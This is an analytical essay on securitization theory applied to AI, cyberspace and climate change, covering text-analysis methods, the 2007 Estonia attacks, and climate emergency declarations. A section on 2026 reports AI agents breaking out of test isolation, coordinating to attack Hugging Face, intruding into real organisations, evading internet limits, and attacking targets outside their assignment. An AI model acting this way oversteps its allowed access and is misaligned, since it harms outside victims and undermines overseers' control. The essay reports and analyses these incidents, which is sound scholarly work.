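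In the European texts, the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" (0.517). In the American texts, it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, the closest neighbour of *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.242). These differences are Guo and Zhang's main evidence that the three governments use the same words for different things. They conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure to keep stable.

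The American result depends on very few words, as anyone can work out from the published figures. The row for "robustness" gives three counts: 280, 15 and 14. The column headings are out of order, since two words cannot share 280 windows if one of them is in only 15. The row makes sense if "safety" is in 280 windows, "robustness" is in 15, and 14 windows contain both. With N for the total number of windows, which the paper does not give, the formula becomes:

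NPMI = ln[(14/N) / ((280/N) × (15/N))] / −ln(14/N) = ln(N/300) / ln(N/14)

For this to equal 0.383, N must be about 2,012. "Safety" is then in 14 per cent of the windows, so about two of the 15 windows with "robustness" would contain it by chance. Fourteen do, which is 6.7 times as many as expected. The logarithm of 6.7 is about 1.90, −ln(14/2,012) is about 4.97, and dividing the first by the second gives the published score.

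A word that occurs once is counted in 15 windows, because the 15-word window moves forward one word at a time. The counts in the appendix confirm this: "machine learning" occurs 8 times and is in 120 windows, and "employment" occurs 16 times and is in 240. "Robustness" and "reliability" are in 15 windows each, so each almost certainly occurs only once in all the American texts. The next two neighbours on the list, "risk mitigation" and "auditor", are in 30 windows each and probably occur twice.

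The finding that Americans understand safety as robustness therefore seems to rest on one passage in one document where the two words appear close together. Any other word that occurred once in the same position would have had the same score. In the EU texts, "robustness" occurs 31 times and shares 141 windows with "safety", ten times as many as in the American texts, yet its score is only 0.161. Such scores can mislead because NPMI tends to give rare words higher scores, which is why researchers who use it usually exclude terms below a minimum frequency.

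A corpus of about 2,000 windows contains a little over 2,000 words, and the terms listed in the appendix occur 1,934 times. Guo and Zhang must therefore have removed almost all other words before they drew the windows. They chose 15-word windows to match the length of a complex policy clause, but 15 of the remaining words could span several sentences of the original text.

The paper's European finding is much firmer than its Chinese one. "Health" occurs 83 times in the European texts and shares 715 windows with "safety", while "stability" seems to occur about nine times in the Chinese texts, which is limited evidence but better than a single occurrence. The Chinese comparison is also harder to interpret because *anquan* covers both security and safety. A fair test would combine the two English words before comparing the words that appear near them with those near *anquan*.

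For the United States, the better-supported neighbour is "harm", which occurs 72 times and has a score of 0.18. Other figures in the paper also fit its account badly. "Right" is connected to 37 per cent of the other terms in the American network but only 31 per cent in the European one, although the EU is supposed to be the jurisdiction that regulates AI in terms of rights. The three governments may well regulate AI as different kinds of thing, and a lawyer could argue this from the statutes, but the American part of the network analysis adds almost nothing to that argument.

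Even with better counts, the method would measure only vocabulary. The fact that two words appear near each other does not show whether an official claimed that anything's survival was at stake. Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have securitized AI and ask what happened next.

### A stronger design, from trade policy

Research on American trade policy shows how to measure securitization in texts more carefully. Politicians increasingly defend tariffs and other trade measures on national security grounds. In *Who Drives the Security Narrative in US Trade Policy?*, Yavuz, Mateo and Dür (2026) studied which politicians do this most. They collected 69,343 speeches, press releases and official statements from 2001 to early 2025. Both parties held the White House during that period, so the researchers could separate the effect of party from that of holding executive office.

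They divided the texts into paragraphs and used Llama-3.1-8B-instruct, a small open language model, to pick out those about trade policy. They then used the model to classify whether each of these paragraphs linked trade to security by mentioning national security, connecting trade with war or peace, or connecting it with resilience or economic security. A text counted as using the security frame if at least one paragraph did.

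Unlike Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, they tested the classifications. The model's F1 score was 0.87 for trade paragraphs and 0.88 for security paragraphs. F1 combines precision (the share of the paragraphs the model picks out that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct paragraphs that it finds), and a perfect score is 1. If precision and recall were both 0.88, about 12 in every 100 paragraphs the model labelled as security would be wrong, and it would miss about 12 in every 100 actual security paragraphs. That is good enough to compare large groups of texts, provided the errors do not fall mainly on one group.

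Yavuz and colleagues expected the executive branch to use security language more than Congress. A president has to appeal to the whole country, and nearly everyone wants security. A president also gains power when trade becomes a security matter. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, for example, lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security without asking Congress.

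Yavuz and colleagues found the opposite: members of Congress were 22 percentage points more likely than executive officials to link trade with security, after allowing for party, text length and year. The gap remained when they looked only at speeches, and when they tested each of the three kinds of security link separately. Within Congress, Republicans used the frame about 5 points more often than Democrats. In the executive branch, the party difference varied between tests.

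The result matters for securitization theory because its examples often treat the legislature as the audience, as when a minister warns of a threat and parliament decides how to respond. But in American trade policy, the legislature talks about security more than the executive does. A study of AI that collected only presidential orders and agency reports would miss this pattern.

Yavuz and colleagues suggest that members of Congress from protectionist districts may use security language to win support elsewhere for measures their own voters want. They also acknowledge that their data lack social media posts, a serious omission for President Trump, and that executive officials often speak about trade in general terms while Congress debates particular measures. The difference between the branches might therefore partly reflect what each was discussing.

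The study's security frame also covers much more than securitizing moves. A senator's statement that factories need more reliable suppliers may count toward the frame under "resilience," even though she claims no threat to the nation's survival and asks for no exceptional measures. The study measures security language very well, but it was not designed to detect the other parts of securitization.

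### What researchers have counted in legislatures

Legislatures have begun to produce enough debate on AI for similar work. The largest study so far, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), is about jobs rather than security. It draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, from January 2023 to April 2026. A search in many languages for words connected with AI and automation narrowed these to 19,411, and a language model then found 5,317 that dealt with AI and work.

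Their most useful idea for studying securitization is to code the diagnosis and the response separately. For each speech, the model recorded whether the speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers. It also recorded whether the speaker wanted to regulate or restrict AI, encourage and invest in it, train workers, or compensate them. The model's instructions left out the speaker's party and the hypotheses, so neither could influence the coding.

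Measuring threats and remedies separately makes it possible to test whether they go together. In these speeches, speakers who saw a threat mostly asked for regulation or restriction, while those who saw an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. Encouragement and investment made up 55.2 per cent of the responses, and regulation and restriction 21.8 per cent. Members of governing parties were more likely than the opposition to speak of opportunity, even after allowing for party family, country and year. As in the trade study, those in power were not the ones who warned of threats most often, although "threat" here means a threat to jobs, wages or working conditions.

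Chueri and Törnberg checked the model's coding against 728 human judgments. The main coder read 538 speeches, and the model agreed with that coder 97.8 per cent of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.947 out of a possible 1. A second person then coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and kappa fell to 0.679. A study of securitization should expect results closer to the lower figure, because many of its cases would be hard to classify as threat logic or risk logic.

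Choosing a model involves a trade-off between capability and reproducibility. Chueri and Törnberg used a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is far more capable than the small model in the trade study. But Google can withdraw a preview version at any time, and then nobody could repeat the coding exactly. An open model avoids this risk because anyone can keep a copy.

Researchers can also derive their categories from the texts. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) describes a way to do this for parliamentary speeches on AI. Open models pick out the sentences that frame the issue, summarize the frames, group the summaries into classes and then label each sentence. This could reveal arguments that theorists hadn't thought of. It is less suitable for testing securitization, because a class called "security" might mix claims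 about survival with ordinary complaints about hackers. The theory already specifies what a securitizing move must contain, so coders should look for those parts.

Acceptance is harder to observe, but legislative hearings offer some evidence because the people giving warnings speak directly to legislators they hope to convince. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings that a US Senate committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The author sorted passages of about three lines into themes by hand to find ideas about AI that recurred across the hearings, and recorded who had and had not testified. Researchers could also use the transcripts to track which warnings senators repeated, challenged or ignored, and then check whether any senators later voted differently.

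### Linking words to votes and rules

A researcher who wants to know whether security framing changes what a legislature does about AI could start with proposals instead of speeches, since a bill or an amendment connects an argument with a decision. She would collect every AI proposal over several years, including those whose sponsors never mentioned security and those that failed, because without the failures she could not tell whether an argument was successful or just common.

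Coders would then read what each sponsor said, without knowing the sponsor's party or the proposal's outcome. They would record four things separately: whether the sponsor claimed a threat to survival, what the sponsor said was in danger, whether there was a deadline, and whether the sponsor asked to set aside a normal rule. Two people would code a sample of the speeches, including plenty of difficult ones, and publish how often they agreed. The published counts should make it obvious if a result depended on a single document or a few words.

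The researcher would also need to name the audience in advance. For most bills this is the members who vote, but the governor vetoed California's SB 1047 after the legislature passed it, so his reasons matter more than the legislators' speeches. When the audience is the members, she would compare their votes with what they had said and done before. A senator who had worried about AI for ten years has accepted the claim, but the latest speech probably did not persuade him.

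Lawyers who had not read the speeches would examine each measure and name any ordinary rule it sets aside, such as a right to appeal or a duty to publish. If the same people judged both the speech and the measure, an alarming speech might lead them to see an ordinary reporting duty as exceptional.

The theory would gain support if proposals presented as matters of survival set aside ordinary rules more often than similar proposals presented as routine regulation, and also won over members who had shown no earlier interest. It would lose support if both kinds of proposal did equally well.

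Events would complicate the comparison. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers in July 2026, legislators had reason both to talk more about security and to favour stricter controls, even if no speech had persuaded them. A researcher could reduce this problem by comparing legislators who heard a particular warning with similar colleagues who did not. For example, House members were invited to a closed-door demonstration of jailbroken models in April 2026. If the attendance list is available, she could compare the bills that attendees later sponsored with those sponsored by members of the same committees who stayed away. Attendees may have been more worried to begin with, so she would need their earlier records too.

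Few legislatures pass many AI laws in a single term, so a study of final votes alone would have too few cases. Including amendments, committee votes, and a second or third legislature would add more. The researcher would still need to read the important cases closely, because a vote may be part of a bargain over something unrelated.

This design would miss decisions officials make under existing powers, such as the American framework for reviewing frontier models, because these involve no proposal or vote. To study them, a researcher would have to start from the change in official practice and look for earlier statements about it.

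## What does the securitization of cyberspace show?

Experts and officials have warned of digital catastrophe for more than thirty years, long enough to compare their predictions with what happened. AI does not yet have a record that long.

In 1991 an American board of computer scientists wrote that a terrorist might soon do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". Until then, computer security had mostly meant writing programs with few serious bugs and keeping intruders out. The 1998 Copenhagen book mentioned the Pentagon's warnings about hackers but set them aside on the ground that they had no knock-on effects for other security issues.

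Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) argued in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* that later events had made that judgment outdated. President Clinton had set up a commission on critical infrastructure, President Bush had issued a national strategy for cyberspace, and NATO had backed a cyber defence centre in Estonia. They argued that speakers make computer networks a security matter by linking them to something larger. Many people who would not accept emergency measures for the sake of a network might accept them for the economy or the state that depends on it.

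### Three mechanisms that support one another

Hypersecuritization is securitization through scenarios of sudden, cascading disaster across many sectors at once. Buzan had coined the word for a tendency to exaggerate threats and overreact to them. Hansen and Nissenbaum removed exaggeration from the definition, because analysts who call a threat exaggerated are claiming to know its real size. A typical scenario, from a 1996 exercise by the American research organisation RAND, combined looted banks, plane and train crashes, power failures at air bases and a manipulated stock market.

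None of this had happened. Nuclear strategists could point to Hiroshima, but people who warned of cyberattacks had to rely on analogy, and many spoke of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". The lack of a precedent let sceptics accuse them of exaggerating. It also helped them, because nobody could prove that the disaster would never come, and ignoring a correct warning would do great harm.

The second mechanism, everyday security practices, concerns ordinary computer users rather than the official routines that the Paris School studies. Someone whose credit card number has been stolen will find it easier to believe that hackers could empty a bank. Officials and companies use such experiences to make the larger danger credible and to ask for users' help. They also treat users as a possible danger, because attackers can use a badly protected home computer against others without its owner noticing.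 FBI officials even suggested that computer owners should need a licence, as drivers do.

Technification presents an issue as one that only technical experts can judge, which makes it look politically neutral. The experts usually do know more than anyone else, but how much privacy people should give up for safer networks is a political question. If engineers settle it as part of a design, the public may never get to discuss it. Technification's calm tone can make it resemble desecuritization, but Hansen and Nissenbaum warn against confusing the two, because technification closes off the public argument that desecuritization allows.

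Each mechanism makes the others more effective. If the whole country could collapse, a careless click endangers more than the person who made it. Small frauds make the collapse easier to imagine. Because nobody has lived through such a disaster, the public has to rely on experts, whose authority then supports both the disaster scenario and the advice to users.

### Estonia, spring 2007

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Many ethnic Estonians saw the monument as a relic of occupation, while many in the Russian minority saw its removal as an attack on their place in the country. Police arrested 1,300 people during the protests, and one person died.

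Attackers flooded Estonian websites with so much traffic that they stopped working. They hit the sites of the president, the parliament, government agencies, news organisations and the two largest banks. Vandals also posted a fake apology from the prime minister and gave his photograph a Hitler moustache.

Estonian officials responded with a securitizing move. The defence minister spoke of "a national security situation", and the chairman of the country's cyber defence committee called the attacks a kind of terrorism. Estonians had made digital services part of their national image and a mark of their distance from the Soviet past, so officials could present an attack on websites as an attack on the country's independence. The other mechanisms also helped, since readers abroad banked and read the news online too, and computer experts supplied impressive figures, such as traffic from about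 fifty countries. *The New York Times* called the attacks the first real war in cyberspace.

The audience that mattered most was NATO, whose members promise in Article 5 of their treaty to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Estonia could not persuade its allies that the article applied. Hansen and Nissenbaum give two reasons:

- Nobody could trace the attacks to the Russian government, although Estonia's foreign minister had publicly blamed it.
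- The attackers had not reached the systems that run electricity, finance or traffic. A bank that closes its online service for an hour hardly looks like a casualty of war, and the *Daily Mail* remarked that no one had died.

Estonia still gained a lot. NATO, the European Union and the Pentagon sent specialists, and within about a year NATO had a cyber defence policy, an authority to manage it and the centre in Tallinn. Hansen and Nissenbaum call this a partial success. The allies refused the exceptional measure but created institutions instead. A researcher who treated newspapers as the audience would have recorded a much fuller success. The talk of terrorism also did harm within Estonia, because international coverage of the government's case left out whatever grievances the Russian minority may have had.

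### What governments did with the warnings

Dunn Cavelty (2014) reported in *Breaking the Cyber-Security Dilemma* that military spending on cyber security was rising, though reliable totals were hard to find. More states were also openly creating cyber commands, military units that may attack as well as defend. In *Beyond Cyber Doom*, Lawson described American policy as centralized and militarized, citing the new Cyber Command and proposals for an "Internet kill switch". (The term "kill switch" reappeared in 2026 in the AI Kill Switch Act.) Surveillance also grew, but after September 2001 governments justified much of it by the danger of terrorism, so warnings about cyberspace explain only part of the growth.

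Dunn Cavelty mainly objects that such measures made networks less safe. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel threatened, and they respond in kind. Cyber weapons are especially likely to cause this because intelligence agencies can't easily find out what a rival has. She extends the dilemma to citizens, because an intelligence agency that wants to read its targets' messages benefits when everyone's messages are poorly protected. Companies that use personal data to sell advertising have a similar interest.

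Part of the trouble is that people want different things from cyber security. *What kind of cyber security?* (Fichtner, 2018) distinguishes protecting data, financial interests and public infrastructure from controlling the flow of information. A government that seeks to control the flow of information can easily undermine the protection of data.

Secret software flaws are a clear example. An agency that discovers a flaw can tell the manufacturer, which protects everybody, or keep it secret for spying. The NSA kept one in Microsoft Windows secret, but a tool that exploited it leaked, and in May 2017 attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. WannaCry struck hundreds of thousands of machines in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, and by one estimate it caused $4 billion in damage. A secret kept for national security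 had helped cause one of the most widespread cyberattacks on record. The NSA wasn't solely to blame, since many victims hadn't installed a fix that Microsoft had issued two months earlier. The NSA may now face the same choice about flaws that AI models find, because Executive Order 14409 put it in charge of judging the models' hacking ability.

### Predicted and recorded harm

WannaCry was serious, but less so than the disasters in the scenarios. RAND's exercise had imagined blackouts and bank robberies happening together. Hackers have since caused an hours-long blackout in Ukraine and robbed the central bank of Bangladesh, but in unrelated attacks. Lacy and Prince, in *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, count both among the events that fit the early warnings. They add that earlier speculation about digital disaster had not included attempts to influence another country's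 politics through hacking and social media, as in the 2016 American election.

In his longer essay, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson calls the catastrophe scenarios unrealistic and traces them to an older Western fear of technology out of control. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective*, returned to his earlier argument that natural catastrophes will always be worse than cyber ones. At least one person who raised the alarm seems not to have believed it. According to *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, a man who wrote one of the first reports in the 1990s was later asked why he had warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor that was clearly not going to happen. He said he had hoped to scare people into action.

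A warning may have been correct even if the disaster never happened, because people may have prevented it. Before 2000, many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared widespread failures when the date changed. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. *Cyber vulnerability* gives two possible explanations: programmers averted a disaster, or the risk was greatly exaggerated, which benefited firms that sold repairs. Some countries that prepared much less also had few problems, which favours the second explanation, though they may have relied less on computers or used software that others had already repaired.

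Lacy and Prince accept that scholars should challenge inflated threats, but they think experts can also mislead by omitting dangers. They borrow the sociologist Ulrich Beck's phrase "organized irresponsibility" for the way officials, companies and researchers decide among themselves what counts as safe. The decision to keep the Windows flaw secret fits this description, because few outsiders knew about the risk and so few could question it.

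### A Dutch test, and an objection

Hansen and Nissenbaum applied their framework to one short crisis. A Leiden University thesis, *Cyber Securitization and Security Policy* (Geelen, 2016), applied it to about three decades of Dutch policy and found that all three mechanisms had grown. In the 1980s officials treated computer crime mainly as a gap in the criminal law. Scenarios of cascading failure entered the debate with the millennium bug. By 2014 the national strategy described a "competent citizen" who installs updates and chooses good passwords.

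The largest change in tone followed a real incident, the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates used to verify that Dutch government websites were genuine. The break-in persuaded opposition politicians who had been wary of new powers and spending despite years of warnings. The Socialist Party, for example, had questioned a plan to spend €90 million on military cyber security, but now spoke of a "digital doomsday scenario" and asked for a "digital fire brigade" of experts.

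Geelen found no historical analogies in the Dutch debates and policy documents, and suggests that Dutch history may have no equivalent of Pearl Harbor. If he is right, hypersecuritization doesn't require an analogy to a past disaster. His evidence comes from one country, and he lists his own subjectivity among its limits.

Olteanu (2024), in *The Copenhagen School's widening security theory in relation to cybersecurity*, raises a different objection. He agrees that states have securitized cyberspace but denies Hansen and Nissenbaum's claim that it is a distinct sector. A sector needs its own referent objects and securitizing actors. He argues that online banking already belongs to economic security, and classified networks to military and political security. On his reading, Estonian officials were warning about Russia, a familiar enemy using a new weapon. Governments also have strategies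 and agencies for counterterrorism, but nobody calls counterterrorism a sector. Olteanu also quotes a 2018 interview in which Buzan said that nothing about the sectors was "set in stone" and that there was still a debate over whether cyberspace is a sector or a part of the others.

Olteanu is probably right about the referent objects, but this does little to weaken the argument for the three mechanisms. Hansen and Nissenbaum already held that speakers have to connect the network to the economy, society or the state, and the mechanisms describe how speakers do this. Researchers can therefore look for the mechanisms in debates about AI without first deciding whether AI is a sector.

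### The same mechanisms in AI

Amodei's fear that a group of AI agents could take over "the entire internet" is a clear case of hypersecuritization. The disaster would be sudden and would harm almost every sector, because almost all of them rely on the internet. Warnings of extinction describe a larger disaster but fit the concept less well, since some people expect humans to lose control gradually. Many warnings about AI also extend the chain of referent objects to humanity, whereas warnings about cyberspace usually stopped at the nation or its economy.

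Everyday security practices are weaker in the case of AI. A victim of card fraud can imagine a whole bank being looted, but a chatbot that gets a date wrong does little to help its user imagine an AI system escaping control. A fraudulent phone call that uses a cloned voice makes the danger of AI more familiar, but the threat still comes from a human criminal. This may change as more people use AI agents at work, because an employee whose agent deletes files it was told to leave alone has seen a minor loss of control. Ordinary users can also do less to help. Installing an update gives other people's computers a little protection, but nothing users habitually do makes a frontier model safer, so the burden falls on developers and on the organisations that give agents access to their systems.

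Technification is easy to find, for example in the classified test behind the American government's threshold for covered frontier models. But AI experts lack the neutral standing that Hansen and Nissenbaum saw in computer scientists. They disagree in public, and many work for the companies whose products they judge. Critics therefore treat them as interested parties, which keeps some of the argument political.

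The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with some safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. Specialists are the right people to produce such numbers, but they have no special authority to say what percentage a society should tolerate.

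### The break-ins of 2026

Hansen and Nissenbaum wrote about warnings that had no past disaster to support them. By the autumn of 2026, people who warned about AI could point to real break-ins. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI reported that it found on 20 July that its own agents, which had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills, were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

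Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

These incidents show that AI agents can enter the systems of real organisations without being told to attack them, and that large numbers of agents can cooperate in doing so. Their developers may also be slow to notice. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its first case about three months after it happened. The incidents also give good reason to doubt that a test environment will contain a capable model.

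The harm was nevertheless far smaller than in the catastrophic scenarios, and smaller than in some ordinary cyberattacks. Fifteen systems is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that WannaCry reached. Hugging Face survived, and Nvidia confirmed in early September that it was buying the company for almost $13 billion. In the known cases, disruption did not spread from one sector to another as it does in hypersecuritization scenarios.

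METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test was scored. That is less alarming than a plan to seize power, but only partly reassuring. People who fear a catastrophe have often argued that an AI system could do great harm in pursuit of a trivial goal, and here a great many agents did something that would be a crime for a person in order to learn about a test. However, developers had set them to work on hacking. The September case is harder to explain that way, but it was also much less harmful.

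Real AI incidents have not united the audience as the DigiNotar breach did in the Netherlands. OpenAI paused some training, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company, but President Trump still called the fear of AI a hoax in September. In the break-ins, agents left the place where their developers meant to keep them, which is the first step in Amodei's scenario. The scenario also requires agents to spread through many organisations and stay there while people try to remove them, and none of the 2026 incidents showed agents doing that.

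## What does the securitization of climate change show?

People who warn about climate change have an advantage over the computer experts of the 1990s, because scientists can measure the danger as it grows. They have also long tried to make climate change a security matter. Oels (2012), in *From ‘securitization’ of climate change to ‘climatization’ of the security field*, notes that heads of government in several industrialized countries called it an existential threat between 1985 and 1992. That language then faded and returned from about 2003. Four later attempts to treat climate change as a security matter had different speakers and audiences.

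| Attempt | Securitizing actor | Referent object | Audience | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council debate, April 2007 | British government | The security of all states, and the survival of small islands | Council members and other UN states | No resolution |
| "Threat multiplier" reports, from 2007 | Retired American officers, later EU and UN officials | American national security, later international stability | Defence and foreign ministries, legislators | Planning, monitoring and early warning |
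| Draft Council resolution, December 2021 | Ireland and Niger | Peace in vulnerable countries | The Council's 15 members | A Russian veto |
| Emergency declarations, mostly from 2019 | Local councils and parliaments, under pressure from activists | Residents and humanity | Residents and national governments | Targets, action plans and small budgets |

### A dispute about who should decide

The British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, chaired the Council's first debate on climate change. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007), she called climate change a matter of "our collective security in a fragile and increasingly interdependent world". Papua New Guinea's delegate, speaking for the Pacific island states, said that climate change threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations. He asked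 the Council to keep the subject under review and to consider, for example, what happens to a country's sovereignty when it loses its land, but he did not want the Council to take over the negotiations on emissions.

China's delegate replied that the Council lacked the expertise and was the wrong place to reach widely acceptable decisions. Pakistan's delegate, speaking for a large group of developing countries, accused the Council of taking over the work of other UN bodies. Oels cites a count in which 80 per cent of speakers agreed that climate change would probably harm the security of people in developing countries. The speakers disagreed about whether the Council, with 15 members, five of them with a veto, should deal with a problem that almost every state was already negotiating elsewhere.

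The same disagreement returned in 2021, when Ireland and Niger proposed a draft resolution to make climate risks a central part of the UN's work to prevent conflicts. The draft had 113 co-sponsors and won 12 votes, but Russia vetoed it, India voted against it and China abstained. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, India's delegate objected to giving responsibility to a body that does not work by consensus. He also complained that rich countries had not paid what they had promised to poorer ones. China's delegate spoke of the need to avoid "securitization of climate issues", which he thought could give developed countries an excuse to neglect their historical responsibility.

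In Balzacq's terms, the draft had much moral support but lacked the formal support it needed. However, its supporters were not asking for an exceptional measure. The American delegate called the draft a "small, necessary and practical step". According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, France backed the text in talks but did not co-sponsor it because it feared that a veto would set back progress on the subject. The peace researchers Krampe and de Coning expected the UN's work on climate and security to keep growing anyway.

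### What the generals asked for

In 2006 CNA, an American research organization that grew out of the navy, brought together 11 retired generals and admirals. Their 2007 report, summarized in CNA's *National Security and Climate Change*, popularized the term "threat multiplier" for climate change, meaning that drought, floods and hunger make existing conflicts worse and weak states weaker. In a 2014 update, the officers went further and called climate change a "catalyst for instability and conflict" (International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2014).

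According to Oels, the officers' 2007 report made two main recommendations, that the government make cutting emissions a priority and that the armed forces prepare to intervene in countries overwhelmed by climate disasters. A defence ministry can prepare for interventions by itself, but cutting emissions depends on power stations, cars and farms, which it does not control. In a defence law of January 2008, Congress told military planners to take account of climate risks, but a bill to limit the country's emissions never reached a vote in the Senate.

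Defence planners have continued to pay attention to climate change. Germanwatch's *Climate Change as a Threat to Security* (2026) reviewed official strategies from six countries and several international organizations. It found that climate change is now firmly established in them, and that most still focus on states and their stability.

### Was climate ever securitized?

Oels wrote in 2012 that "all observers agree" the securitization of climate change had failed. In 2013, Diez and Grauvogel wrote in *Securitising Climate Change, Framing Climate Change* that "few analysts would doubt" it had succeeded. They discussed many of the same reports and speeches but had different ideas of what counted as success.

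Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde concluded in 1998 that environmental issues mostly stayed within ordinary politics. Maria Julia Trombetta, a scholar of environmental security, later described what exceptional measures on climate might look like: Security Council limits on emissions, military attacks on polluting factories, and surveillance of each person's emissions. Nothing of the kind has happened. Oels contrasted climate policy with the responses to the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008, when leaders held crisis talks and pushed laws through with little consultation. On climate, leaders sent almost every request back to the existing UN negotiations. Sears likewise counted global warming and the climate emergency as failures of securitization.

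Trombetta thinks securitization should instead be judged successful if it leads to policies that governments would probably not have adopted otherwise. Her example is a European Union plan that included raising the share of renewable energy to 20 per cent. She attributes the plan partly to worries about climate and energy security. Her test can detect smaller effects, but nobody can observe what the EU would have done without the security argument.

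Trombetta also argues, more persuasively, in *Environmental security and climate change* (2008) that environmental problems are changing security practice, with more prevention and management alongside emergency response. Oels, using the Paris School's approach, reaches a similar conclusion and calls the process the "climatization" of security. Defence planners apply their own tools, such as scenario exercises, to the climate, and also learn to use climate models. Oels admitted in 2012 that the change was hard to detect. Germanwatch's review suggests that it has since become easier to find, at least on paper.

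In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry offers a third reading, in which climate policy mostly follows risk logic, so the lack of emergency measures is not a sign of failure. In *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues found that officials used this kind of security language while presenting their plans as "business as usual".

The answer also depends on the country. Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann compared four countries and found that Americans spoke mostly of danger to their territory, while Germans spoke more of danger to individuals and often used risk language to counter alarm. The Mexican debate was less securitized than either and emphasized risks to individuals and the planet. In Turkey, attempts to securitize climate change largely failed. None of the four countries' governments took emergency measures on the scale of the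 threat that speakers described.

Some governments have taken harsh measures against climate protesters rather than against emissions. Legal Planet's *Climate change is finally heating up politics* (2023) describes these crackdowns as "climate societal securitization". Here the referent object is a way of life that depends on fossil fuels, and the people who want to change it are treated as the threat. A researcher who looked only for emergency measures against emissions would miss these crackdowns.

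### What changed after the declarations

Darebin, a council in Melbourne, made the first climate emergency declaration in December 2016. By 2025 more than 2,300 jurisdictions in 40 countries had made one, according to *Beyond the words*, an article on the campaign website Climate Emergency Declaration. Most of these bodies gained no special powers, though the word "emergency" usually suggests them. In Britain, over 69 per cent of local authorities had made a declaration, according to IEMA's *Local authorities and climate action*, but local authorities there had no clear legal duty to tackle climate change.

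Some councils did commit money. In an early British count, DeSmog's *Local Councils Commit £2 million to Tackle Climate Emergency* found that Oxford and South Cambridgeshire had set aside almost 1 per cent of their annual budgets. Lambeth, in London, had set aside £85,000, or 0.03 per cent of its budget. Many councils also aimed to become carbon neutral by 2030, twenty years before the national deadline.

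National law changed too, but it is hard to attribute the change to the emergency declarations. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, and by the end of June Britain had raised its legal target for 2050 from an 80 per cent cut in emissions to net zero. But the motion was not binding, and the government had asked its climate advisers to review the target the previous autumn.

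The best evidence on what councils did after declaring a climate emergency comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where 39 of the 79 councils had declared one by the end of 2022. *Beyond the words* summarizes a study which found that 34 of them later wrote dedicated climate action plans. The campaigners call this a vindication, but many of these councils might have written a plan anyway, since 38 of the 39 belonged to regional climate alliances. The study did not examine the 40 councils that made no declaration, and it does not show whether emissions fell.

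The declarations seem to have done little harm to democracy. Ruiz-Campillo, Castán Broto and Westman (2021) analysed 300 of them in *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments' Declarations of Climate Emergency*. They found no sign that councils were suspending normal rules, according to *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene*, and some declarations opened discussions with social movements and businesses. Councils could also revoke a declaration. Port Macquarie-Hastings, in New South Wales, declared an emergency in March 2021 and revoked it by seven votes to two after local elections, according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *UK* page on such reversals. Supporters of the reversal treated the climate work as an ordinary question of spending, calling it a "misuse of council resources".

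### Does the word "emergency" persuade people?

In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) showed more than 2,300 people mock tweets of news stories that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The choice of term did not affect fear, hope, support for policies or willingness to take political action, but "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy.

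Larger experiments also found little benefit from stronger words. For *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024), Danielle Goldwert and colleagues ran two experiments with 6,132 people in total, the first in 63 countries. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that about three quarters of participants in the first were willing to act, whichever term they read. *Should we change the term we use for “climate change”?* describes an experiment with 5,137 Americans in which Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra found that unfamiliar terms generally lowered concern and support for policies. They advise using familiar ones. The environmental news site Grist reports that "crisis" backfired among conservatives in an earlier study in Taiwan.

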